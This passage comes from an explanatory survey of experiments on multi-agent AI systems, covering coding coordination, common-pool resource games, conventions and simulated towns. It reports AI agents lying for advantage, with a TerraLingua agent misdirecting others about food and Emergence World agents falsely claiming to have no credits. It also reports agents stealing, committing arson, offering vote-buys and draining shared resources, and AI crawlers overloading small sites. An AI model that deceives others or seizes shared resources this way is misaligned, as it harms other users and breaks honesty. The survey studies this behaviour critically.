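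The evidence that pairs gave up less often is stronger. A single agent sometimes wrote a file or two and quit. Across three models and four tasks, 31% of 131 solo runs ended this way, compared with 5% of 94 runs with two agents and the full system. Some of the improvement probably came from just having a second agent. If each agent independently quits 31% of the time, both will quit about 9% of the time.

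Adding more agents didn't help. Sonnet's average score on the ledger fell to 0.55 with three agents and 0.49 with four.

Claiming files worked better through a tool than through chat, although the evidence is thin. On another task, two agents using only chat claimed files at the same moment, and neither noticed the conflict. That run failed, and it was one of only two that used chat. All seven runs with the claim tool succeeded. The tool helps because it returns an error when a file is already claimed, so agents don't have to notice the conflict themselves.

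Strict locks might have made things worse, however. Runs in which agents changed unclaimed files scored slightly higher than runs in which they claimed everything, 0.67 against 0.58. In two of six runs that Cho and Lee studied closely, an agent fixed a bug in its partner's file, a repair that a lock would have prevented.

### Knowing what is already finished

A lock also doesn't stop an agent from repeating work that another has completed. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) simulated 32 agents choosing from a shared pool of tasks. The agents were simple scripted programs, not language models, and the tasks involved no real code. The table gives averages over several runs.

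| | No coordination | Locks only | Locks and a record of finished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed work that repeated a finished task | 78% | 64% | 0% |
| Conflicting edits | 410 | 138 | 48 |
| Different tasks finished per round | 2.3 | 3.8 | 8.0 |

With locks alone, one agent could finish a task and release the lock, and another could then take the lock and repeat the task. The record prevented this, but the 0% follows from the design, because Sarkar programmed the agents to skip any task marked as finished. Language models may overlook or ignore such a record.

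Sarkar, who built the coordination software used in the simulation, concludes that agents need both locks and a shared record. The simulation shows that locks alone weren't enough, but it didn't include a test of the record without locks, so it doesn't show that agents need both.

### Conflicts between real pull requests

The agents in these experiments worked on tasks designed to test coordination. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents made to 2,807 real projects between December 2024 and July 2025. About 79% of them were open at the same time as another agent's pull request to the same project. These overlapping pairs conflicted 19.8% of the time when both came from the same kind of agent, such as OpenAI's Codex, and 41.7% of the time when they came from different kinds. The lower rate is more typical because nearly all the pairs came from the same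 kind of agent.

In 58% of the reported conflicts, both agents had changed the same part of a file. In another 27%, one had edited a file that the other had deleted, and in 15%, both had created the same new file with different contents. Letting agents claim files could keep two of them from editing the same file at once, but they would still have to agree on whether the project needs the file.

A pull request can also conflict with changes that the project has already accepted. *AgenticFlict* (2026) simulated merging 107,026 agent pull requests into the main version of each project, and about 28% conflicted. It included only pull requests that projects hadn't accepted, so the rate for all agent pull requests is probably lower. Neither study measured human programmers in the same way, so these rates don't show whether agents' changes conflict more often than theirs.

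### Preventing overwrites or knowing intentions?

In AgentRoom's tests, Sonnet scored 0.21 higher with the full system than with separate copies. The shared folder, which prevented overwrites, accounts for 0.12 of that gain, and the instructions and tools, which helped agents learn each other's intentions, account for the other 0.09. With Haiku, the shared folder accounts for nearly the whole gain. Preventing overwrites therefore seems to have provided at least half of the benefit on this task, although the samples are small and part of the folder's benefit may have come from letting each agent see what the other was writing.

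In CooperBench, messages between agents reduced merge conflicts but didn't raise the success rate, because the agents' changes often didn't work together even when they merged. The two results probably differ because the tasks do. Agents can divide a ledger of 15 files between them, but two agents changing the same function each need to know what the other intends.

### Do newer models change the picture?

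In May 2026, CooperBench (2026) reran the benchmark with GPT-5.5 and gave the agents better ways to share work. A single agent passed 56% of tasks, and a pair that could exchange code through Git passed 51%. A team in which one agent led and combined both agents' work passed 61%.

The gap between one agent and an ordinary pair was 20 percentage points with GPT-5 and only about five with GPT-5.5. The newer model accounts for only part of that change, because the earlier pairs couldn't see each other's code. Sharing code also caused a new problem. In 32% of the pairs using Git, the two agents ended up with identical code that had one of the features but not the other.

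CooperBench then removed the team's tools one at a time on a set of 50 tasks. A few runs without the scratchpad or task list produced no result, so the totals for those two conditions are lower.

| Team set-up | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| All tools | 31 of 50 |
| Without the scratchpad for sharing work | 15 of 46 |
| Without the shared task list | 20 of 48 |
| Without the prescribed working procedure | 35 of 50 |

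The scratchpad and task list both let agents see what their partner was doing, and removing either lowered performance far more than removing the procedure did. On the full benchmark, teams did about equally well with and without the procedure.

The team's advantage over a single agent is small and may depend on the agent program, the software that runs the model. CooperBench (2026) found that with a different program, a team passed 29 of 50 tasks and a single agent passed 28. Teams using the original program were also slower, taking a median of 4 minutes 23 seconds per task compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds for single agents, because the leader had to combine the work after its partner had finished. In 87% of the team's failures, the combined code was too broken for any tests to run.

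Two agents using GPT-5.5, the newest model in any of these experiments, no longer did much worse than one. They did slightly better than one only when they had shared code, a shared task list and someone in charge of combining the work.

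## Do AI agents exhaust a resource they share?

Shared folders and task lists help AI agents that all want the same program to work. They help less when agents draw on a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, because the agents have to limit how much they take. Researchers have mostly studied this problem in small simulated games. AI agents made the resource last to the end of some games and emptied it within a few rounds in others.

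### How much restraint a stock needs

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, use a game that makes the limit easy to calculate. In each round, n agents harvest from a stock S, and each agent chooses whether to harvest with restraint or intensively. A restrained agent takes S/2n and an intensive one takes S/n. If a share c of the agents are restrained, the stock left after the harvest is

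S′ = cS/2

What is left then grows, up to a maximum of k, and the next round begins with

S′(3 − 2S′/k)

Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tons of fish and starts full. If everyone is restrained, 50 tons remain and grow to 50 × (3 − 1) = 100, so the lake is full again. If 80% of the agents are restrained, 40 tons remain and grow to 40 × (3 − 0.8) = 88. The round after that leaves 81 tons, and the stock keeps falling until regrowth matches the harvest. From then on it is the same in every round, so

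S = (cS/2)(3 − cS/k), which gives S = k(3c − 2)/c²

At c = 0.8 the stock settles at 0.625k, or 62.5 tons, and at c = 2/3 the formula gives zero. The stock therefore declines to zero if a third or more of the agents harvest intensively, and it runs out in one round if they all do.

| Share of agents restrained | Tons after 1 round | Tons after 10 rounds | Tons in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
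| 90% | 95 | 87 | 86 |
| 80% | 88 | 65 | 63 |
| 70% | 81 | 37 | 20 |
| 60% | 72 | 14 | 0 |

Every agent has a stronger incentive to harvest intensively in a large group, although one agent doing so harms each of the others less. Suppose one agent harvests intensively for 20 rounds while the others stay restrained. In a group of four, it collects about 15% more than it would if everyone were restrained, and each of the others collects 42% less. In a group of 64, it collects 97% more, and each of the others collects only about 1.5% less.

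### Strategies written by three models

Willis and colleagues described this game and two others to three models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked the models for selfish or collective strategies, using four words for each attitude, such as "opportunistic" for selfish and "altruistic" for collective. Each model first described a strategy in plain language and then turned it into a program. These programs, rather than the models themselves, played the game for 20 rounds. They could react to the stock and to how many others had shown restraint in the previous round, but they could not communicate or identify who had done what.

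This method made large groups practical to simulate because no model had to be called during play. The models wrote 9,216 strategies, which Willis and colleagues combined into groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 with varying mixes of the two attitudes. They measured each group's welfare, which is its total catch on a scale from the lowest possible (0%) to the highest (100%).

In the common-pool game, all-collective groups of Claude or GPT strategies did well at every size. When most strategies were selfish, larger groups did worse. Gemini's groups of four did well with any mix, but even its all-collective groups of 64 reached only about 50%. One likely reason is that Gemini's collective strategies were less restrained. Across all possible situations in a short four-player game, they chose restraint 33% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude's and 67% for GPT's.

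The exact wording mattered too. In this game, all three models responded to the word "collective" by writing strategies that were closer to the selfish ones than to the "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial" ones.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude for their assistant. After playing in random groups, each user looked at one other user's results and was more likely to copy that user's choices if the results were better. The table shows the results after about 2,000 rounds of copying. In the public goods game, agents pay into a fund that benefits everyone. In the threshold game, they all lose a benefit unless at least half of them contribute.

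| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Threshold | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |

Small groups gave collective users a chance to benefit from each other's restraint. If half of all users choose the collective attitude, one in 16 random groups of four consists entirely of collective users, and others are likely to copy them because they do well. A random group of 64 almost never consists entirely of collective users. In nearly every large group, selfish users earn more than the collective users in it, so selfish choices spread.

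The simulation shows the direction of imitation's effect, but it does not forecast what real users will do. It assumes that people see each other's results, care about nothing else and can switch models freely. Changing how strongly users responded to results altered the figures, but larger groups still did worse.

Restraint was also harder to sustain because the players could not communicate or identify one another. They could not agree on a limit, and a player that noticed overuse could not tell who was responsible. It could respond only by taking more itself, which also hurt the players that were still holding back. On r/place, by contrast, the *Mona Lisa* group could trade territory for labour because it knew whom it was dealing with.

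### Fishing villages that can talk

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that many later tests of this kind use. Five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, so the group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely.

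GPT-4o, the best of 15 models, made the resource last all 12 months in 53% of runs across the fishery and two other scenarios with the same mathematics. Most models exhausted it within a month or two. In tests of four of the more successful models, preventing the agents from talking to each other increased overuse by 22%. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) confirmed that large models could sustain the fishery, but found that small ones could do so only if their prompt spelled out what would happen if everyone took too much.

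In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested newer models on a similar lake. Each agent now needed seven tons a round to survive, so five agents needed 35 of the 50 tons available. Some groups could pass laws, but the table covers only groups that could not. Each model had five runs.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 rounds with nobody starving | Average rounds before the run ended |
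|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 of 5 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 of 5 | 10.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3 of 5 | 12.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 3 of 5 | 11.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 5 | 11.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 of 5 | 8.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 of 5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 2.6 |

The two lowest-ranked models failed in opposite ways. Haiku's agents overfished in every round and soon emptied the lake. Most of Mistral Large's agents starved, even though they never took more than the lake could replace.

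Overall, all five agents survived to the end in 21 of the 40 groups. In a second version of the game, the lake's capacity gradually fell to 65 tons, so it could eventually replace only 32.5 tons a round. Only two of 40 groups kept all five agents alive, although careful saving in the early rounds could have made this possible. When capacity fell to 56 tons instead, no group kept all five alive, but the lake could not have fed them all however well they managed it.

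### An energy reserve that renews too slowly

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests at what point agents begin to exhaust a resource. Four copies of a model play households that generate electricity by day and use it at night. Each household needs 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night beyond its own supply, so the four together need 11 kWh from a shared reserve. They can also use less electricity or contribute some of their own to the reserve.

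The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and partly renews itself. With S in the reserve, a capacity of K and a renewal rate of r, it gains

rS(1 − S/K)

each day. The gain is greatest when the reserve is half full, where it equals rK/4. By changing only r, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set this maximum above, at or below the 11 kWh that the households needed.

Each agent was prompted to keep its own electricity supply going for as long as possible. The prompt included a warning that drawing heavily on the reserve could reduce everyone's future supply, but no instruction to cooperate, and the agents could not communicate. The table shows how far the reserve fell below half full, averaged over 24 rounds. Each figure comes from ten runs.

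| Model | Maximum renewal 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 10 kWh | 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% | 13% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | under 1% | 24% | 46% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 58% |

All three models preserved the reserve when it could renew as fast as they needed and drained it when it renewed more slowly. At the slowest renewal rate, the agents nearly emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs, on average after 14 to 20 rounds depending on the model. This hurt the agents themselves, since they had to buy electricity from outside, at least 93% of it in the second half of the game.

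The shortage was small. At the slowest rate, the four households together needed 1.83 kWh a night more than the reserve could replace, or 0.46 kWh each. Each household used a total of 10 kWh a night, so cutting that by less than 5% would have kept the reserve half full.

Selfishness alone does not explain why the AI agents failed to preserve the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested households would preserve it if each round mattered 95% as much to them as the one before. At 90%, they would drain it about as badly as the agents did. The agents behaved as if they cared too little about later rounds, but they may instead have planned poorly or misunderstood how the reserve renewed. Longer reasoning cut Gemini's shortfall from 46% to 10% but did not help GPT or Grok.

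### Paying a fair share whatever the stakes

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents respond to stakes. Six players start with 40 units each and may pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund misses its target of 120, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with probability p. The game has no resource that regrows, but players must again give something up to prevent a shared loss.

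Each player keeps 20 units if everyone pays a fair share of 20, and an average of 40(1 − p) if nobody pays, where p is the risk of loss. Paying therefore benefits the group only when p is above 50%. Yet four of the five models paid about 20 units at every level of risk above zero, and four of the five also paid at zero risk, when paying could achieve nothing.

Huynh and colleagues then told the agents that only their own final payoff mattered. The table shows average payments per player.

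| Model | No risk, no stated goal | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The selfish goal stopped most of the pointless contributions, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing its fair share at high risk. Haiku and Gemini still contributed in full to avoid a 10% risk. A very cautious player might do the same, so the contributions at zero risk are better evidence of a fixed habit.

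Groups that contribute exactly the target also have no margin for error. Under the original prompt, all-Gemini groups always reached the target. When a Qwen agent replaced one of the Gemini agents, the groups reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round.

Huynh and colleagues also simulated players copying whichever model earned more. When the whole population was one group of six, copying favoured Qwen, which contributed least. In a population of 30, it favoured Gemini, which contributed its fair share, at moderate and high risk. The larger population therefore helped cooperation, which seems to contradict the finding by Willis and colleagues that larger groups hurt it.

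The two results are compatible because Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population but kept the groups at six. Within a group, whoever contributes less always ends up with more. In a population with many small groups, players also compare themselves with members of other groups, and those in successful groups tend to come out ahead. Groups of four in a population of 512 offer the same advantage, but it was weak in the threshold game, where only 18% of users in such groups stayed collective.

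### When generosity drains the group

In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) gave each of five small open models its own supply of energy. Every token a model generated used energy, and larger models used more per token. Agents earned energy by answering exam questions, which served as jobs, and agents that solved the same question split the reward. Twelve new jobs appeared each day for 30 days, so agents could reduce each other's rewards but could not deplete a shared stock.

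Telling agents to maximise the group's total energy made them more generous but did not make the group better off. Agents told to maximise their own energy never donated any. The three smaller models earned more than they spent and lasted all 30 days, while the two larger ones always ran out. Agents told to maximise the group's total often revived larger models that had run out by giving them energy. But with this instruction, all five models spent more than they earned, and two of the smaller ones sometimes ran out too.

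Before each round, the agents could recommend jobs to each other. When Hansen and colleagues removed this discussion, the number of times agents chose the same job rose from 13 to 21 per run under the selfish goal and from 9 to 21 under the cooperative one. They conclude that discussion was vital to coordination. But discussion also used energy, so without it more agents stayed active and competed for the jobs. In another version, where each token used less energy and all five agents stayed active, they chose the same job 19 or 20 times per run even with discussion. Discussion may have helped much less than the first comparison suggests.

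### Model, prompt or game?

The choice of model, the instructions and the scarcity of the resource all affect how agents manage what they share. In Rehm's game with a stable lake, GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in every run and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none, under the same rules and instructions. In the study by Huynh and colleagues, one sentence about the goal cut Haiku's payments at zero risk from 18 units to almost nothing. With both the lake and the energy reserve, scarcity caused models to fail that had otherwise succeeded under the same instructions.

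Scarcity had the most consistent effect, and GPT-5.4 Mini's results may explain why. In the stable lake, its agents each took an average of exactly seven tons a round, the amount they needed to survive. If five agents each kept taking seven tons while the lake's capacity fell to 65, they would empty it in about seven rounds, and GPT-5.4 Mini's runs in that version all ended after eight. Agents that take only what they need would likewise preserve the energy reserve when it renews quickly and drain it when it renews slowly. A model's success with a plentiful resource is therefore weak evidence that it can manage a scarce one.

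The energy agents could not talk to each other, but that can't fully explain their failure, because Rehm's agents could and still failed when the lake shrank.

Haiku's results also show the risk of calling a model cooperative or selfish in general. When it chose its catch round by round, it emptied the lake in Rehm's game in under three rounds. But when Willis and colleagues asked it for a collective strategy in advance, the programs it wrote did well even in groups of 256. The researchers had also explicitly asked it to show concern for the group, and the two games differed, so it is unclear how much planning ahead helped.

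No study varied the model, the prompt and the game together in a way that shows how much each contributes to the outcome. Most of the tests used small, cheap models, and stronger ones may plan better. Other experiments add institutions such as punishment and voting, which Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) built into a similar game in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*.

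### Crawlers on small websites

Outside the laboratory, AI companies already strain a shared resource by sending crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically, to collect training data. According to Willis and colleagues, crawlers competing for data from small code-hosting sites accidentally knocked some of the sites offline. They cite a March 2025 notice in which one such site, SourceHut, said the crawlers were still flooding it with traffic.

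Web crawlers that share a site have an incentive like that of players in the common-pool game. Suppose a site can handle 100 requests a second and its human visitors make 20. If ten crawlers each make five requests a second, the total is 70 and the site works normally. If one crawler doubles its speed, it gets its data twice as fast and the total rises only to 75. If all ten do so, the total reaches 120 and the site slows down or fails for everyone.

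Unlike a fish stock, a server's capacity recovers as soon as traffic falls. But a crawler's owner may lose little if the site fails after the crawler has copied what the owner wanted, whereas the agents in the energy game still depended on the reserve they had drained. Crawlers are also often ordinary bots that run at speeds set by companies, so their behaviour is better evidence about those companies than about how language models make decisions.

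A website's owner can refuse requests, which gives them more control than anyone had over the simulated lakes. The owner can limit how many requests the site accepts from each IP address, but a crawler can get around the limit by using many addresses, as the bot writers on One Million Checkboxes did.

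## Do AI agents form alliances, conventions and laws of their own?

Researchers wrote the rules of the fishing and energy games, but in other experiments AI agents could decide some things among themselves, such as which of two names to use, what to draw together or which acts to forbid. They agree easily when nothing depends on the outcome. There is much less evidence that they form lasting alliances or pass laws that change how they behave. Some of what they seemed to invent came from their instructions or from the people running them.

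### Agreeing on an arbitrary choice

A convention is a choice that works because others make it too, such as driving on the left. *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) tested whether agents could reach one without a leader. Half the group started with option "k" and half with option "z". One randomly chosen agent at a time saw a list of every other agent's current option and replied with the one it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier turns, and the prompt didn't tell them to agree.

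Let m be the lead of k, meaning the share of agents that support it minus the share that support z. For nine of the ten models, an agent's chance of picking k closely followed

(1 + tanh(bm))/2

where tanh is a function that roughly equals its input near zero and levels off at 1. The number b, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. If b is zero, the agent picks at random. If b is very large, it almost always joins the bigger side.

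Suppose 60% of the agents support k, so m = 0.2. With b = 0.5, the next agent picks k 55% of the time, which is less than 60%, so the lead tends to shrink. With b = 1.5, it picks k 65% of the time, so the lead tends to grow. The dividing line is b = 1, and below it no majority lasts. Above it, the lead settles at the value that the rule reproduces:

m = tanh(bm)

At b = 1.5, this gives m = 0.86, with 93% of the agents on one side.

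Full agreement requires a stronger majority force, b. Even when everyone else supports k, an agent picks z with probability about e^(−2b), so a group of N agents that has nearly agreed still has about N × e^(−2b) dissenters. That number drops below one when b exceeds (ln N)/2, the same threshold that De Marzo and colleagues derive. This threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Larger groups therefore need a stronger majority force, but for most models the force weakened as the group grew. The table shows the group size above which full agreement became very unlikely.

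| Model | Group-size limit |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000, the largest group tested |

These models all date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. The limit generally rose with a model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning, so newer models may agree in larger groups, but a trend across a handful of old models is weak evidence for that. The largest groups also had few trials. De Marzo and colleagues timed only one run with 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents.

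When 150 Llama agents failed to agree, the simulation split them into groups by the option they favored and let each group try again, until the groups were small enough to agree. The result resembles a community breaking into factions, but the agents did not choose to separate.

The experiment also deliberately gave agents a meaningless choice. When the options were "yes" and "no", models preferred "yes" so strongly that the rule no longer described their behaviour. Agents that have a stake in the result, like Ana and Ben with their different plans for one account, face a harder problem. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo said the study, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, did not show that agents could already work together on complex tasks. De Marzo also warned that conformity alone could lead a group of individually well-behaved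 agents to settle on something harmful.

### Drawing on a shared canvas

*Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (Auber, 2026) describes experiments with the Poietic Generator, a shared canvas with no set goal. Each participant sees the whole canvas but can paint only one square of 20 by 20 pixels. Auber has run versions of it with people since 1986. In one session, a kindergarten child drew a small house, and within minutes the other children had filled the canvas with copies.

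Auber asked 25 AI agents to observe the canvas and do something together. Each drew an elaborate pattern in its own square and justified it at length, but the squares did not form a common picture. Auber's explanation is that people can only take in a simple image, which pushes them towards shared forms, while a language model can describe any jumble if it has enough words.

Auber then changed the agents' instructions in three stages. In the first, nine agents had to describe the canvas within a word limit, and any agent that could not do so had to copy a neighbour. Shapes soon spread from square to square, though partly because the agents had been told to copy.

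In the next version, agents tried to raise a score that a separate agent calculated for the whole canvas:

U = C_w − C_d

C_w is how much it takes to produce the picture, and C_d is how much it takes to describe it. A face scores highly because the pixels could have been arranged in countless other ways, yet one word describes the result. Agents began completing each other's shapes. One drew an oval next to something like a cat, and several others turned the pair into a cat drinking milk. They also often reduced an area to a plain circle when a detailed but recognisable object would have scored better.

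In the last version, agents also had to predict how the canvas would change. The system published a ranking of the best predictors and let agents follow them. Some agents gained followers and kept them until a new pattern appeared elsewhere, when others took the lead. Auber calls this an early form of hierarchy but acknowledges that the public ranking may have strengthened it. Even before the ranking was added, Auber had noticed that some agents were imitated more than others, but the order of agents in the prompt or their positions on the canvas could also explain that. Sessions lasted about an hour, and none had more than 25 agents.

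These experiments can show how agents come to share a style, but not whether they would form alliances to defend territory. Players on r/place negotiated because anyone could paint over anyone else's work. The Poietic Generator makes such vandalism impossible, so its agents don't need allies.

### Keeping a convention alive without memory

The canvas agents saw only the previous step, so they had little to build on. Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, gave agents a longer record that decayed over time. Three agents shared a store of text for 100 cycles. After each cycle, software scrambled some letters in older entries, and it deleted entries after about 16 cycles. The agents' only memory between cycles was the store and their messages. Their instructions were to be curious and creative, to "Explore and play!" and to continue their work.

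The agents invented stories and regularly used some of the names in them, such as Aetheria and Lyra, for 20 cycles or more. A few names lasted almost the whole run. By then the entries that introduced them were long gone, so the agents must have picked up the names from recent entries and repeated them in new ones. To rule out names that the models tend to produce anyway, Jones and Hauert looked separately at those that appeared in only one of the ten runs.

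Agents in every run also began labelling entries by cycle number, as in "cycle_47_summary". Jones and Hauert think this was probably because each prompt gave the cycle number. In some runs, agents relied heavily on these labels, putting 59% to 97% of their writing under them and reading it in the next cycle while the text was still fresh. In others, they kept adding to a few long entries whose older parts were rotting. In two runs, they made up hundreds of descriptive labels and often never read the entries again.

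The experiment shows that a convention can outlast both the agents' memory and the text that started it. Jones and Hauert point out that they ran no version without decay, so the experiment does not show that decay caused the agents to cooperate. The three agents also had nothing to compete for.

### Orders and manifestos

In *TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, twenty agents started on a grid where they had to find food, could live for at most 100 turns and could have offspring. They could give energy to their neighbours or take it from them, and could leave notes that others could read, edit or destroy. The researchers ran eight versions of this world five times each and used other language models to label the behaviour in the logs.

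Some of the notes read like laws. Late in one run, an agent wrote a note ordering all agents to report to a particular square and threatening those who did not. Agents replied with manifestos for independence, and a later note contained a threat to destroy any unauthorised collaboration. The exchange shows that agents can write in the language of government and rebellion. Showing that they had a government would require evidence that some agents obeyed or suffered for refusing.

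Other notes were more practical, such as lists of food locations and plans for sharing energy. In one note, an agent lied that there was little food to the south, and its recorded reasoning was that this would keep others out of its way. Such hostile acts were rare, and agents shared energy in every version.

To test how much the notes mattered, the researchers ran a version in which agents could write them but not read them. The population split into an average of 16.6 separate communities, more than in any other version, and aggression per agent was the highest. But these populations survived longest, an average of 2,251 turns compared with 1,671 in the standard version. Shared notes therefore seem to have helped groups stay together but not to survive longer. The researchers suggest that agents with less to read found it easier to concentrate on survival.

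Groups with plentiful food showed more aggression, territorial conflict and dominance than groups in any other version. Their agents could look back over 20 turns instead of one, but agents in another version had the same memory and scarce food, and they fought less. The food is therefore a more likely cause than the longer memory, though five runs are a small sample. Plenty did help agents in the fishing and energy games, where they could not attack each other.

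### Five towns with a legislature

The company Emergence AI gave its agents a way to pass binding laws. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of a simulated town, each with ten agents and run for 15 days. Four of the towns used one model each, and the fifth mixed all four models. Agents needed energy to stay alive and credits to restore it. They could talk, trade, publish articles and use more than 120 tools.

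Any agent could propose a law, which passed if 70% of the agents supported it. A separate administrator agent then carried it out, for example by changing the constitution or removing a resident. The table shows how each town fared. Crimes are mainly punches, thefts and arson.

| Town | Survivors, out of 10 | Crimes as a share of all actions | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
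| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | about 1.4% | 15 |

The figure for the mixed town is an estimate from its 237 crimes and the separate rates for each agent. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and saw the same general outcomes, but every number comes from a single run. They do not claim to rank the models, which were mostly the companies' smaller and cheaper ones.

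Agents could die only by running out of energy or through a vote to remove them, so violence could not kill them directly. The GPT-5-mini agents never voted, so they must have run out of energy. Crime alone can't explain why the Grok agents all died within the first week, because the Gemini agents committed crimes at a slightly higher rate and all survived.

The Claude agents passed 12 measures on their first day, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. In total they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. The voting rules probably made the agents look more united than they were. A proposer counted as a supporter, so a proposal passed once six others voted for it, and the remaining three agents may never have needed to vote. Proposals received an average of 5.7 votes.

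A growing constitution is also weak evidence that the laws work, because Akkil and colleagues counted the new articles but didn't measure whether agents obeyed them. One decision in the mixed town had no effect. The agents approved the creation of a new resident called Lux, and two of them published a letter welcoming it. The town hall marked the proposal as carried out, but Lux never appeared.

### Promises, lies and deals

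The agents often tried to make deals but rarely completed them. In the Grok town alone, agents offered something in exchange for votes about 25 times. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two cases of vote-buying, and in one the recipient returned the credits. They found no completed bribes.

Agents could label each other as friends, rivals or collaborators, and in the Gemini town they labelled 43 of the 90 possible relationships. But applying a label requires no sacrifice, and the agents with the most labels also lived in one of the most violent towns. Agents repeatedly giving something up for each other would be better evidence of an alliance.

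The Claude town had no crime, but its agents did commit fraud. On 18 occasions confirmed by the records, an agent told another that it had no credits and needed one when it actually had some. This was the highest count of any town, but one lie told to five agents counted as five, so there were fewer separate lies. The Grok agents also had much less time in which to lie.

### How the design invited crime and law

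To create moral dilemmas, the designers gave the agents tools for punching, stealing and setting fire to buildings, so the agents did not think up crime by themselves. They described the arson tool as an extreme crime, to be used only by a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A fire closed a building for four hours. No town could have had arson without that tool, however hostile its residents were.

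The main prompt called violence criminal but also listed punching and intimidation as ways to restore influence, one of four needs that agents had to maintain. Some roles also encouraged conflict. Anchor, the "conflict mediator", was told to manufacture productive conflict and use physical confrontations, and Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, was told to take what it could. In the Grok town, fighting broke out within hours when Blackbox punched Anchor and Anchor hit back.

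The designers also wrote law-making into the instructions, though the agents decided what to propose. The original constitution made voting on proposals a civic duty, and getting a proposal accepted restored an agent's influence.

All five towns had the same tools, prompts and roles, so these can't by themselves explain why the towns turned out so differently. The choice of model clearly mattered. The results also depend on the design, so we can't infer much about agents that edit code or documents from a crime rate of 5% in a town with a tool for arson.

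### Claude agents in the mixed town

The mixed town had two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents. Two of the Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the town's 237 crimes. Flora set more fires as the run went on. Akkil and colleagues give her total as 28 in one place and 56 in another.

A Claude agent called Kade threatened Flora on day 10 and then stole from it twice, after Flora had burned Kade's home and the library twice each. These were Kade's only offences in 4,122 actions, and the other Claude agent committed none. In the all-Claude town, the agent with Kade's role committed none in 1,826 actions.

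Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift and argue that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of those around it. Retaliation is a simpler explanation, because Kade acted only against the agent that had burned its home. Nobody burned anything in the all-Claude town, so we can't tell whether Kade would have responded differently there. All three offences also happened in one episode of one run.

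The Grok agents changed more. Crimes made up 4.6% of their actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that calmer neighbours restrained them. Their roles may also explain the difference, because the mixed town's three Grok agents filled only three of the ten roles, and a Gemini agent had Anchor's combative role. Comparing each Grok agent with the one in the same role in the all-Grok town would help separate the effect of the neighbours from that of the role.

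In an earlier experiment, Project Sid, Altera AI placed large populations of agents in Minecraft in 2024. According to Akkil and colleagues, those agents took on specialised roles, managed resources together and spread a religion. The experiment ran for four hours, and because it used models from one company, it could not show how much the agents' behaviour depended on the choice of model. It also had only informal norms, whereas in Emergence World a vote could remove a resident.

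### Moltbook and the people behind its agents

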